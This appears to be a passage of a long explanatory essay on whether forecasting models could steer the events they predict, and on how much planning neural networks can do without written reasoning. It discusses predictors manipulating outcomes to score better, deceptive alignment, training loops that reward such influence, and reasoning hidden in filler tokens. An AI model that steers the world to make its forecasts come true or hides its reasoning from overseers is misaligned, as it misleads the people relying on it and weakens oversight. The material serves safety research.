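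Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, point out another weakness of training on resolved questions. Rewarding a model for matching one known outcome can teach it to rationalise that outcome instead of weighing the evidence available at the time. Developers also have to keep the answers away from the model. One solution is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. Xu et al. describe FutureWorld, in which a model researches open questions and receives its reward once they resolve. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) reports reinforcement learning on 680 questions, chosen so that the model could not find the outcomes by searching the web.

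When a predictor is trained on questions whose outcomes are not yet settled, its forecasts could in principle influence those outcomes. Training would reward this influence only if people read the forecasts before the event and acted on them, and if the reward depended on what then happened. A forecast that stays in a training log has no influence, and one that is combined with many others has little. Treutlein and Hudson show this for a simplified prediction market in which the public forecast is a weighted average of the traders' reports. Each trader's incentive to misreport shrinks in proportion to the trader's weight. In the crowdfunding example, a trader with a tenth of the weight would exaggerate by about half a percentage point, compared with 7.5 points for a forecaster who alone sets the published number.

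### What past data leave undecided

Although training on past data gives no reward for influence, the trained model may still take its influence into account once people start reading its forecasts. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the training data contain no cases in which the model's own prediction changed the outcome. Training therefore neither rewards nor penalises allowing for that effect. Whether the model allows for it when its forecasts are published depends on how it generalises.

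Three models might learn from the same records of old banks. The first estimates the chance of a run from the bank's finances, without accounting for the newspaper's readers. The second also predicts how readers will react, and searches for a number that will still be accurate after they have read it. The third calculates the expected score of every number and prints the one with the best score. All three give the same forecasts for old banks. When the newspaper starts publishing, the second may print 10, 60 or 90 per cent, and the third will print 100 per cent if it uses the quadratic rule.

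Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model might also start from a guess about its own forecast and follow the reactions for only a few steps. If the guess is 50 per cent, one step gives 47.6 per cent and two steps give 44.6 per cent. Neither forecast would be accurate once published.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a post by Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, calls a predictor consequence-blind if it ignores the effects of its prediction when it chooses what to predict, and consequence-aware if it doesn't. Hudson and Treutlein see consequence-blindness as the ideal for safety, because it removes every incentive to manipulate the world. They think it is unlikely to arise by default and know of no reliable way to train for it, partly because a forecast can affect its own accuracy in many ways. People may react to it, other AI systems may predict it and act accordingly, and it may change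 which questions people ask next.

They are more hopeful about honest reporting. A predictor that reports its estimates and one that maximises its score must both estimate how likely the event is. The second must then calculate which report would score best. In training, the answer is always the estimate itself, so the extra calculation adds complexity without improving the score. If training favours simple solutions, it should therefore favour honest reporting. An honest reporter that accounts for its readers' reactions isn't fully consequence-blind, and it must still report one of the fixed points, but it doesn't select the one with the higher score for that reason.

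Developers might supply the missing examples with a procedure based on Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle. They would update the model only on a random sample of forecasts that they hid until the events were over. Hudson and Treutlein note that this is slow and expensive, and that it can fail if users who don't get an answer ask the same question in other words. A published answer to the reworded question can influence the event that the hidden forecast is about.

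Two such oracles can together bring back the problem. Suppose two companies use separate oracles to forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices as if nobody will read its own forecast but people will read the other's. If publishing the first forecast makes it inaccurate, the second forecast changes to account for the effects, and the first then changes in response to the second. The forecasts can only settle at a fixed point, where neither changes in response to the other, even though neither accounts for its own influence.

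### Whether planning comes free

The simplicity argument can apply to planning as well as to honest reporting. A robot that runs a factory has to plan in the real world, because it must replace missing materials, negotiate with suppliers and repair itself. Training therefore has to build a planner, whatever goal that planner ends up with. A predictor trained on past data never has to make anything happen. A model with no ability to plan could predict that data just as well and would be simpler, so training should tend to produce it.

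The reply is that planning may not be a separate component that training could leave out. A good predictor builds models of the world and may search over ways of solving a problem, and those abilities could amount to planning. Hubinger and colleagues add that a language model must predict people, who pursue long-term goals. A strong model therefore probably needs machinery capable of long-term optimisation, even if it uses that machinery only to predict people.

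The reply weakens the claim that a predictor has no use for planning, but it doesn't show that a predictor would plan its own forecasts. A predictor that models a banker weighing the effects of an announcement represents planning, but to steer a bank run it must also apply that planning to its own output and rank possible forecasts by some goal. Training on past data doesn't reward this extra connection. How much complexity the connection adds depends on the network, and it could differ between a small classifier of balance sheets and a large language model trained on thousands of discussions about self-fulfilling forecasts. Simplicity arguments also depend on gradient descent finding something close to the simplest solution, which is hard to verify when nobody can measure the complexity of a learned algorithm.

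### Prediction as an easy goal to instil

Hubinger and colleagues think predictors are the easiest case they know of for giving a trained model the goal its developers intended, because most of the complexity of predicting text lies in modelling the world. Given a good model of the world, specifying the goal of predicting the next observation adds little complexity, whereas specifying a goal such as satisfying human preferences adds much more, because it requires defining what counts as a preference and whose preferences matter.

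Training a model to predict text makes deceptive alignment less likely. A deceptively aligned model has some other goal and performs well in training only because that helps it later. The usual argument for expecting deception is that an arbitrary long-term goal may be simpler than the intended one, so training finds it first. If the intended goal is prediction, that advantage mostly disappears. A deceptive model must also care about the future and know that it is in training, but training on text directly rewards only the current prediction, and a model gains relatively little from understanding its own place in the world.

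Hubinger and colleagues list several weak points in this argument. The goal also includes an account of where the data come from, such as which websites in which years, and there are many ways to extend that account to new situations. Later reinforcement learning might turn the machinery for predicting human plans into a planner that serves the model's own goals. And when people ask the model about worlds that never existed, they have no outcome to check the answer against.

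A model trained to predict could learn to output the most likely observation, or to output whatever minimises its expected loss. Hubinger and colleagues treat both as possible non-deceptive results of training. The two goals are equivalent on past data but differ in whether they give the model a reason to steer outcomes. Hubinger and colleagues also observe that a predictor that maximises the accuracy of each forecast separately has an incentive to make the world predictable. Developers could therefore instil the goal of accurate prediction, avoid deception entirely, and still get a predictor that pushes a bank towards a run.

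### Four ways steering could arise anyway

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence even if no gradient passed through the effects of its forecasts during training. The predictor may generalise from historical data to doing so. It may search over possible forecasts, either by design or because it learned to. Selection other than gradient descent may favour predictors that exploit their influence. Finally, developers may one day build powerful models without using gradients.

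Among the ways training could produce a predictor that steers outcomes, selection other than gradient descent has the clearest experimental support. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests for such steering with a small prediction task. A learner predicts two numbers that vary randomly around zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number but removes the variance of the first, so it lowers the total error over time if that variance is larger than 0.25.

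Plain gradient descent passed the test by predicting zero, as the stop-gradient analysis would suggest. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies settings such as the learning rate. They ranked learners by their loss at the end of each interval. By then, a learner that had strayed above 0.5 had made its own task easier, so the procedure could copy it for doing so. They found high rates of failure with population-based training, although each learner had only two adjustable numbers and no planning machinery.

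The same happened in a simulated news service, where recommenders trained with the outer loop changed users' interests earlier, faster and by more than recommenders trained without it. Because Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that recommendations would affect users, its results do not measure how large such effects are in real services. They do show that changing the training procedure can increase the effects without changing the scoring. As a remedy, the researchers rotated learners among copies of the environment, so that no learner stayed to benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the small tests but not in the news simulation.

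Ordinary engineering contains similar loops. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of an automated search that ranks training settings by total score over a period in which forecasts affect events. Customers can create such a loop without any software. If newspapers hire the forecasting company with the best record, a company whose published forecasts settle at 10 or 90 per cent gets an average quadratic score of 0.91, and one whose forecasts stay at 60 per cent gets 0.76. The newspapers would choose the first company, but they couldn't tell from its record whether it tends to save banks or to ruin them. Ranking models on resolved questions avoids this for the same reason that training on them does.

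A gradient-free process, such as evolving a population of programs, would carry the same risk if it selected programs on live results. Selecting on historical results would not reward influence over outcomes, but the resulting program could still generalise badly. Generalisation is the hardest of Hudson's four possibilities to assess from training alone, because a model that ignores the consequences of its forecasts and one that considers them have identical records until somebody publishes their forecasts.

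If a predictor learned to search, its steering would most closely resemble the behaviour in the theorems. A network that already compares candidate answers by expected score would only need to account for how its readers would react to each one. Training on past data wouldn't penalise such a network, but a feedforward predictor would have to fit the whole comparison into a single pass.

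## How much planning fits in one forward pass

Depth limits how far a feedforward predictor can follow the consequences of a forecast more than how many forecasts it can compare. Suppose the newspaper's network considers every whole percentage from 0 to 100 for the bank run. The expected score of one forecast doesn't depend on that of another, so the network can calculate all 101 in parallel, then find the highest in seven rounds of pairwise comparison. Calculating f(p), the probability of a run once readers have seen the forecast, is harder. If Tuesday's queue outside the branch depends on Monday's, and Wednesday's on Tuesday's, the network may have to work through the days in order, using some of its layers for each.

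### Following a chain of moves

Suppose every move in a line of chess is forced, and the input to a network is a list that pairs each position with the next. The network has to name the position after k moves. Suppose also that one layer can do one round of lookups, in which any position in the list can fetch another position's entry. Attention, the part of a transformer layer that copies information between tokens, can do this.

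The simplest method looks up the position after the first move, then the one after the second, and so on. Each lookup needs the result of the one before, so k moves take k layers, even if the layers are wider and can do more lookups at once.

Doubling the number of moves looked ahead at each layer is faster. In the first layer, every position in the list fetches its successor's successor, so each entry points two moves ahead. In the second layer, every position fetches the entry of the position it points to. That entry points two moves further, so each position now points four moves ahead.

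| Layers used | Moves followed, one per layer | Moves followed by doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 |

If the last position points to itself, a lookup that overshoots the end still returns the last position, so a chain of k moves takes log₂ k layers, rounded up. The method needs more width, because every position in the list does a lookup in every layer. It also needs the whole list in advance. An ordinary game doesn't provide one, and with about 30 legal moves per position, looking three moves ahead means considering about 27,000 move sequences.

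### What the circuit proofs establish

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can take only a fixed number of dependent steps in one forward pass. It can handle ever longer chains only if some shortcut combines many steps into one, and for some problems such a shortcut probably doesn't exist.

The formal version uses threshold circuits. These consist of simple gates, each of which outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a constant number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, consider a transformer T with a fixed number of layers, whose width may also grow as a power of n. They assume that a program with very little memory can compute its weights. Then there are a constant D, a polynomial s and a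 threshold circuit Cₙ for each n, such that

depth(Cₙ) ≤ D, size(Cₙ) ≤ s(n), and Cₙ(x) = T(x) for every input x of length n.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) placed transformers with limited numerical precision in TC⁰. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) places them in the same class even with far more precision than is practical, so the limit doesn't come from rounding.

One problem that probably lies outside TC⁰ is graph connectivity, which asks whether any route leads from one point of a network to another. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can solve it if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the number of points. Their construction is the doubling method, extended to points with several outgoing links. If B_ℓ(i, j) means that a route of at most 2^ℓ links leads from i to j, then

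B_{ℓ+1}(i, j) holds if B_ℓ(i, k) and B_ℓ(k, j) both hold for some k.

Each doubling takes two layers, and the full construction takes 18 + 2 log₂ n layers for n points, with the logarithm rounded up. A network with 32 layers can handle 128 points. It also needs n³ blank padding tokens to work in, which is over 2 million for 128 points. With 80 layers the formula allows 2.1 billion points, but the padding would come to about 10²⁸ tokens, so for large graphs the number of tokens becomes impractical long before the number of layers does.

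Merrill and Sabharwal also tested what networks learn in practice. They trained transformers to track a sequence of rearrangements of five objects and give the combined rearrangement after each step. At a fixed width, the longest sequence the best network could follow doubled in length with every 4.8 added layers. On their fitted line, 6 layers can follow about 23 rearrangements and 24 layers about 313. Doubling the width of a six-layer network added only about 7 rearrangements.

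These proofs concern inputs that grow without limit, and they require a correct answer on every input. For any fixed input size, a deep enough network can solve the problem, and a shallow network could in principle store a table of every answer, although the table would soon become impossibly large as the inputs grew. A network can also be right on most of the cases it encounters while failing on the worst ones. The theorems therefore don't rule out a search a few moves deep on a small problem, such as a bank run that develops over three days. The claim that connectivity lies outside TC⁰ also rests on unproved conjectures.

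*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts the longest chain of elementary operations between one readable token and the next. Its upper bound for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T for a text of T tokens, or 11,662 at the maximum length. Adding up 4,096 products already takes a chain of 12 such operations, so the bound doesn't mean that Gemma can look thousands of moves ahead. The paper also notes that, under widely believed conjectures, planning in an environment where actions have partly random results is beyond circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically.

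Other architectures have different limits. In a recurrent network, which passes an internal state from token to token, the possible depth grows with the length of the text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that refines its text over repeated steps. The upper bound on this model's depth is 608,016 operations if people can't interpret the intermediate states and 23,571 if they can. The upper bound for the corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, is 21,235.

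### Chess without search

Because a chessboard always has 64 squares, how well one forward pass can replace search in chess has to be tested by experiment. The largest network Ruoss and colleagues trained was rated 2895 against humans on Lichess but 2299 against other programs there. The version of Stockfish that labelled its training data was rated 2713 against programs. In the researchers' own tournament, the network finished 412 rating points behind that version of Stockfish, which corresponds to an expected score of about 9 per cent against it.

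Ruoss and colleagues give three possible reasons why the network did much better against humans than against programs. Humans tend to resign lost positions, whereas programs play on. Few people on Lichess play against programs, so the two sets of ratings may not be comparable. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may exploit more reliably than humans do.

Resignations matter because the network was bad at finishing games it had already won. The training data gave every forced mate that Stockfish found a 100 per cent chance of winning, whether the mate took three moves or five. In one game, a smaller version of the network could have forced mate in three but chose a move that led to mate in five. The slower mate would still win if the network followed it through, but the network evaluates each position without any record of its earlier moves, so it may switch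 to another winning line at every turn until it blunders or the game is drawn.

To address this, the researchers brought back some search. When the network and Stockfish both valued all of the network's top five moves above 99 per cent, Stockfish chose among them. The network's rating therefore includes some help from Stockfish's search in positions that were already won.

With 9 million parameters, the version of the network that outputs a move directly in one pass solved 65.7 per cent of puzzles, against 83.3 per cent for the version that estimates each move's value. Ruoss and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the amount of data, since each position provides only one best move but about 30 move values.

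They also tested depth while holding the number of parameters constant. Networks with 2 and 4 layers solved 54.7 and 40.5 per cent of the puzzles, while those with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5, 81.3 and 79.5 per cent. More layers could in principle let a network carry a search further. The jump between 4 and 8 layers fits that idea but is weak evidence for it, because most kinds of computation benefit from some depth and the deeper networks also had to be narrower.

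Better network design narrows the gap to chess engines that search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes Chessformer, which Ruoss and colleagues say outperforms their own networks at a similar size and with less computation. A version with 240 million parameters found a famous king walk from a game by Nigel Short, which the paper presents as an example of long-term planning.

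### A short plan that training fails to find

In the chess experiments, a search computed the answer to every training example. Ordinary text contains no such labels. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a far easier planning task, but language models failed to learn it from examples of correct answers.

The *path-star* graph has several arms of equal length running out from a centre. The input lists the links in random order and names the centre and the end of one arm. The model has to write out the path from the centre to that end. Nothing at the centre distinguishes the right arm from the others, but each point on an arm has only one link back towards the centre. A model that traced the path backwards from the end before writing anything would therefore never have to choose between arms.

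Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers, one from scratch and one pretrained, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. They trained the models on up to 200,000 graphs of the same shape until the models fitted them perfectly. On new graphs of that shape, the models picked the right arm about as often as they would have by guessing, which is half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five.

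The cause is teacher forcing, a training method in which a language model learns to predict each token from the *correct* tokens before it. Once the model is given the first point on the correct arm, it can find each later point by following the link from the previous one, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. To check for it, they started the trained models down a random arm. The models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

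Because of the cheat, the model can learn the whole backward trace only from predicting the first point on the arm. If the trace takes l steps and the model could learn any of c operations at each step, there are cˡ possible procedures. A single wrong step generally makes the answer wrong, so a procedure that is almost right scores no better than a guess and provides no signal for gradient descent to follow.

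When Bachmann and Nagarajan had the models write the path backwards, even those trained from scratch could learn it, because each step was then a simple lookup. They also tried replacing the earlier points of the answer with a dummy token during training, which forces a model to work out the whole path from the graph. This succeeded on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models couldn't even fit the training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also describes the method as inconsistent, but counts its successes as further evidence that teacher forcing causes the failure on this task.

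In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) removed the cheat by asking only for the first point on the correct arm. They trained each model on arms of a single length and counted each point on the arm as one planning step. An eight-layer transformer trained from scratch learned to plan three steps but not four. Adding layers, width or attention heads didn't raise this limit.

The obstacle is therefore probably the training rather than the network's capacity, since the doubling method needs only two rounds of lookups for four steps. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers trained on both short and long problems learned to plan at least 15 steps in one pass. Short problems are easy enough to learn on their own, and each longer one then only requires repeating the same operation once more.

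### Frontier models without written reasoning

Much larger language models plan only a little further on this task. After fine-tuning, Qwen 2.5-7B reached three steps, and Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o reached five. Xu and colleagues couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, so they tested a version from March 2026 with its reasoning switched off. It reached five steps without examples and seven with examples in the prompt. "Reached" means that the model did better than guessing, by a strict statistical test, for at least one number of arms, though it may still have been wrong most of the time.

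Models that had learned to plan five steps could do better than chance on as many as eight, although models learned nothing from training directly on six, seven or eight steps. When Qwen 2.5-7B failed on longer arms, 95 per cent of its wrong answers were points on the correct arm but too far out, which suggests that it began to trace back from the goal and stopped early. Models that Xu and colleagues trained to write out the backward trace could plan 20 steps after only 20 training updates.

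These figures come from a deliberately uniform puzzle. Real problems often contain clues that make some steps unnecessary, so seven steps is not a general limit on what GPT-5.4 can do in one pass.

Questions that require combining two facts are another measure, and smaller models can fail even at these two steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which the model reads the birth years of three people, then reads that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. It must then give the birth year of someone in the second group. No model with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reliably beat the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. Other wordings and answer formats didn't change the result.

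A model can also fail a two-step question when it has stored both facts in its weights. This may be partly because a network that finds the first answer in its later layers can't send it back to earlier layers that hold the second fact. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, cite an experiment in which Biran and colleagues corrected up to 66 per cent of the wrong answers by copying a late layer's activations into an earlier layer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes running the same layers repeatedly, so that the result of one lookup is in a form that the next can use.

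Brauer and colleagues tested two much larger open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on questions that need intermediate results. Without writing any working, the models had to find the last letter of the capital of a given Indian state, the sum of two atomic numbers, or the result of a chain of equations, such as 3y − 79 when x = 51 and y = 2x − 21. In some tests the researchers put *filler tokens*, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 upwards, between the question and the answer.

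| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Last letter of a name the model must first recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Sum of two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The dots contain no information about the question, but the model still runs all of its layers at each one, and later positions can read the results. In effect, the dots add width. Padding tokens also count as width in Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC⁰ even with filler. Consistent with this, the intermediate values of the equations appeared in the same order through the layers with and without filler, but with filler they were spread over many positions instead of one.

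To test whether the models used these values, Brauer and colleagues took DeepSeek's stored activations at the dots for one question and inserted them while it answered another. With 100 dots, this changed the answer to the equations in about 35 per cent of cases, and in 6 per cent the model gave exactly the answer to the other question.

Filler helps some large models more than others. Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on the letter questions, from 43 to 47 per cent, and not at all on the sums. Filler placed before the question made no difference in any of the tests, presumably because those positions can't attend to a question that comes after them.

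Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in text, also benefited from filler when the researchers suppressed its written reasoning. When told not to reason in words and shown examples, it produced the filler itself in 71 per cent of attempts. On those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7 to 45.8 per cent when it counted to 25 before answering.

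## Look-ahead found inside chess and Sokoban networks

When a one-pass chess network sacrifices its queen on g8, its moves don't show whether it represents the knight moving to f7 later. Researchers have to examine its activations to find out, and they mainly use two methods.

*Probing* tests whether a network's activations contain a piece of information. Researchers record the activations in many board positions and train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict something from them, such as where a piece will land two moves later. Because the probe might work out the answer by itself, they also train one on the activations of a network with random weights, or on the raw board, and see how much worse it does. Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information.

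*Activation patching* tests whether a network uses particular activations to choose its move. Researchers run the network on a position and on a slightly altered copy, perhaps with one pawn removed. They then rerun it on the original position, replacing the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered copy. If the network gives the right move a much lower probability, the original activations at that square contained information it used to choose that move. A simpler variant, *ablation*, sets activations or weights to zero.

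### Leela Chess Zero without its search

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, applied these methods to Leela Chess Zero. They studied only the engine's policy network, without its tree search. This network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that turns a position into move probabilities in one forward pass. It learned to match the results of searches that an earlier version of the engine had run, so it is a case of amortised planning. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token and scores a move using only the final activations at the squares where the piece starts and lands. The researchers guessed that it might also store information about later moves at the squares those moves involve.

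In one puzzle, White plays a knight to g6 with check, a pawn has to take it, and a white rook then mates on h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves. If Leela looks ahead, its activations at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6.

Many positions don't need look-ahead, so the researchers filtered 900,000 Lichess puzzles down to 22,500, or 2.5 per cent. They discarded any puzzle in which a far weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave one of the player's correct moves a probability above 10 per cent, or in which Leela gave one of those moves less than 50 per cent. The opponent's reply also had to be predictable, because otherwise there would be no single third move to look for.

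The researchers also used the weak network to choose the altered positions for patching. They looked for changes that turned Leela's output away from the right move but hardly affected the weak network's output, so that patching would pick out whatever Leela computed and the weak network did not.

Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the altered square or the first move's landing square also mattered, as expected from the network's design. The largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

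One attention head, L12H12, seems to carry much of this information from h4 back to g6. Each layer has 24 such heads, and each head copies information between squares using 4,096 weights, one for every ordered pair of squares. In L12H12, the weight for copying from the third move's landing square to the first's was the largest of the 4,096 in 29.8 per cent of puzzles. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of puzzles, while setting the other 4,095 to zero had a much smaller effect.

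Other heads seem to work out what the third move would achieve. Leela has 78 heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles that continue past the third move, the researchers took the heads for the piece that makes that move and stopped them from passing on information from the square where it lands. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

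A probe on Leela's activations after layer 12 predicted the third move's landing square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Jenner told the podcaster Daniel Filan, in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that subtracting the probe's direction often damaged Leela's play, but that other changes to the activations did similar damage. The evidence that Leela *uses* the third move therefore comes from patching and ablation.

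Jenner also told Filan that the effects are large where they occur but absent in some puzzles. They are much stronger when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, as in a sacrifice. Such puzzles make up 83 per cent of the filtered set and 47 per cent of the original set. In the remaining puzzles, zeroing the single weight in L12H12 had less effect than zeroing all the head's other weights, so the head may do something else there.

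### Further ahead, and along two lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested the same network for look-ahead to later moves, counting both players' moves. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. Probes could also predict the landing square of the seventh move (the player's fourth), with low accuracy but better than on a network with random weights.

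How much a later move matters depends on the captures around it. The square of the player's next move has a strong effect if the opponent captures the piece that just moved and the player then moves elsewhere. The effect is weak if the player instead captures on the square the opponent just moved to. This pattern seems to hold at different points in a line, and L12H12 seems to carry information back from the fifth move as well as the third. Cruz interprets this as evidence that Leela applies a general mechanism at several distances rather than a separate learned rule for each.

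Cruz also tested 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two good first moves roughly equal probability. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to start the *other* line. Part of this effect is automatic, because the probabilities add up to one and lowering one move's probability raises the rest. But patching that square could weaken its own line only if Leela used information stored there, so the network seems to represent how both lines continue.

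### Right inside, wrong in the output

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that Leela's look-ahead can work without determining its move. They passed each layer's activations straight to the network's output stage, which shows what Leela would play if it stopped at that layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer gave the right move but the final layer gave a wrong one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using criteria close to those of Jenner and colleagues.

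The three kinds of evidence for look-ahead also appeared in puzzles where Leela found the solution but then discarded it, though the causal effects were somewhat smaller. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles that Leela solved. But 87.3 per cent of the discarded solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela replaced the solution with a quiet move in 68.3 per cent of cases.

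Leela's later layers increasingly favour safe play. When the researchers shifted the activations in layer 13 to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. The search that supplies Leela's training targets gave the right moves an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits, so the training objective did not cause these failures. Caution presumably helps in ordinary positions, and the network also plays cautiously in positions where doing so loses the win.

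Likewise, if researchers found the depositors' reactions represented inside the newspaper's forecasting network, they still wouldn't know whether that representation determined the number the newspaper printed.

### What would separate look-ahead from search

Unlike look-ahead, search requires the network to evaluate several candidate lines and choose between them. Researchers could test for search by changing the network's internal state so that the end of one line looks worse. If the network is searching, the value it assigns to that line should fall, and it should switch to another. Cruz's experiment shows two lines and a shift between them, but it doesn't identify the values assigned to them.

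Jenner described to Filan an unpublished test that comes closer. In a few puzzles with two ways to begin a mating sequence, Leela's estimate of its winning chances stayed high when the researchers interfered with one of the two moves but fell when they interfered with both. A search that keeps the better of two options would give this result. The researchers had no easy way to find many such puzzles, so they never turned the test into a full experiment.

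*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* shows that, in positions with one clearly best line, Leela represents future moves along that line. In a 2024 post with the same title, Jenner says that these results don't show search. A network could follow a single promising line and, if it failed, fall back on some safe move without comparing lines. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela does sometimes compare them. He also says that the mechanisms are much rarer in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions.

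He also doesn't expect Leela to explicitly represent the goal of winning. A search built from chess-specific heuristics could work without such a representation. Such a network wouldn't be a mesa-optimiser under the 2019 definition, even if it searched, because that definition requires an explicitly represented objective.

A commenter on Jenner's post doubted that Leela looks ahead and suggested that it has learned *multi-move patterns* instead. It would learn that a knight move to g6 is strong when the king stands on h8 and a rook can reach the h-file, then gradually learn exceptions, such as when a black bishop can drop back to h6 and block the mate. This pattern also depends on whether the rook can use h4, so patching h4 would do the same damage whether Leela used patterns or look-ahead. Combinations that training never covered would distinguish the two explanations, because patterns would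 fail there but a general procedure for following moves would still work.

Jenner answered that there is no sharp line between the two. A network might learn a mate for one exact set of squares, for any file, or for any way of trapping a piece, and he would place Leela somewhere in the middle of that range. In his view, the attention heads are evidence against a store of separate patterns, because the same heads do similar work across a broad range of positions. The commenter suggested a cleaner test. Developers could train a network to choose moves and to predict forced mates, but leave one tactical idea out of the mate-prediction examples only. A network that looks ahead would still predict the mate by playing through the moves it already knows.

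The same critic later ran Leela on 1,895 composed chess problems with only one winning move. It chose the right first move in slightly more than half, but its results didn't look like calculation. Leela solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, although longer mates are harder for a player who calculates. Its average estimate of its winning chances was only about 40 per cent when it found the first move of a mate and about 30 per cent when it missed the move, so it apparently often found the move without evaluating the position as won.

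Jenner replied that these problems may be so hard that Leela often gets the first move right by luck, or because the move looks natural. His own filter was meant to exclude such cases. The paper's results partly support him, since in its puzzles patching the third move's square also lowered Leela's estimate of its winning chances. He and the critic disagree less than they seem to, since the critic accepts that Leela may mix pattern recognition with occasional look-ahead, and Jenner finds it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of its strength. Cruz also says the experiments can't definitively separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

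### A network that repeats its computation

Leela runs its layers only once per position, but a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban runs the same layers repeatedly. In the game, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to finish.

The network, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs them three times before each move, feeding the output of the last layer back into the first. That gives it nine layers of sequential computation per move. It also keeps its internal state from one move to the next, so over ten moves it can apply 90 layers of computation to the same plan.

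The Sokoban network's training also differed from Leela's. Reinforcement learning rewarded the network for placing boxes and finishing levels, and penalized it slightly for each step. The developers gave it no game simulator, search procedure or examples of moves chosen by search. Any planning it does must have developed because it increased its reward.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) says that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. For every square of the board, Bush, Chung and colleagues trained one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes used only the agent's activations at that square, but did far better than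 probes that used the raw board.

Put together, the predictions traced connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw the network replace a shorter but blocked route with a longer one. It extended routes forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, which they compare to a parallel search from both ends. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans consists largely of such examples, but the researchers also steered the agent by changing the plans inside the network.

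In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a network of the same type on harder levels. Their probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps before they happened. When they edited the planned direction of a box, the agent followed the edit in 49.3 per cent of cases. This rose to 82.5 per cent when they counted a case as a success if the edit worked for any of the three alternative directions that didn't obviously ruin the level. Editing the agent's own planned path had much less effect, so the plan seems to consist mainly of where the boxes will go.

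### Walking in circles to gain time

Because the network keeps its internal state, it can improve a plan before it moves. Showing it the opening position six extra times before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. During those extra steps, the plan that the probe read out became longer and more accurate. In levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

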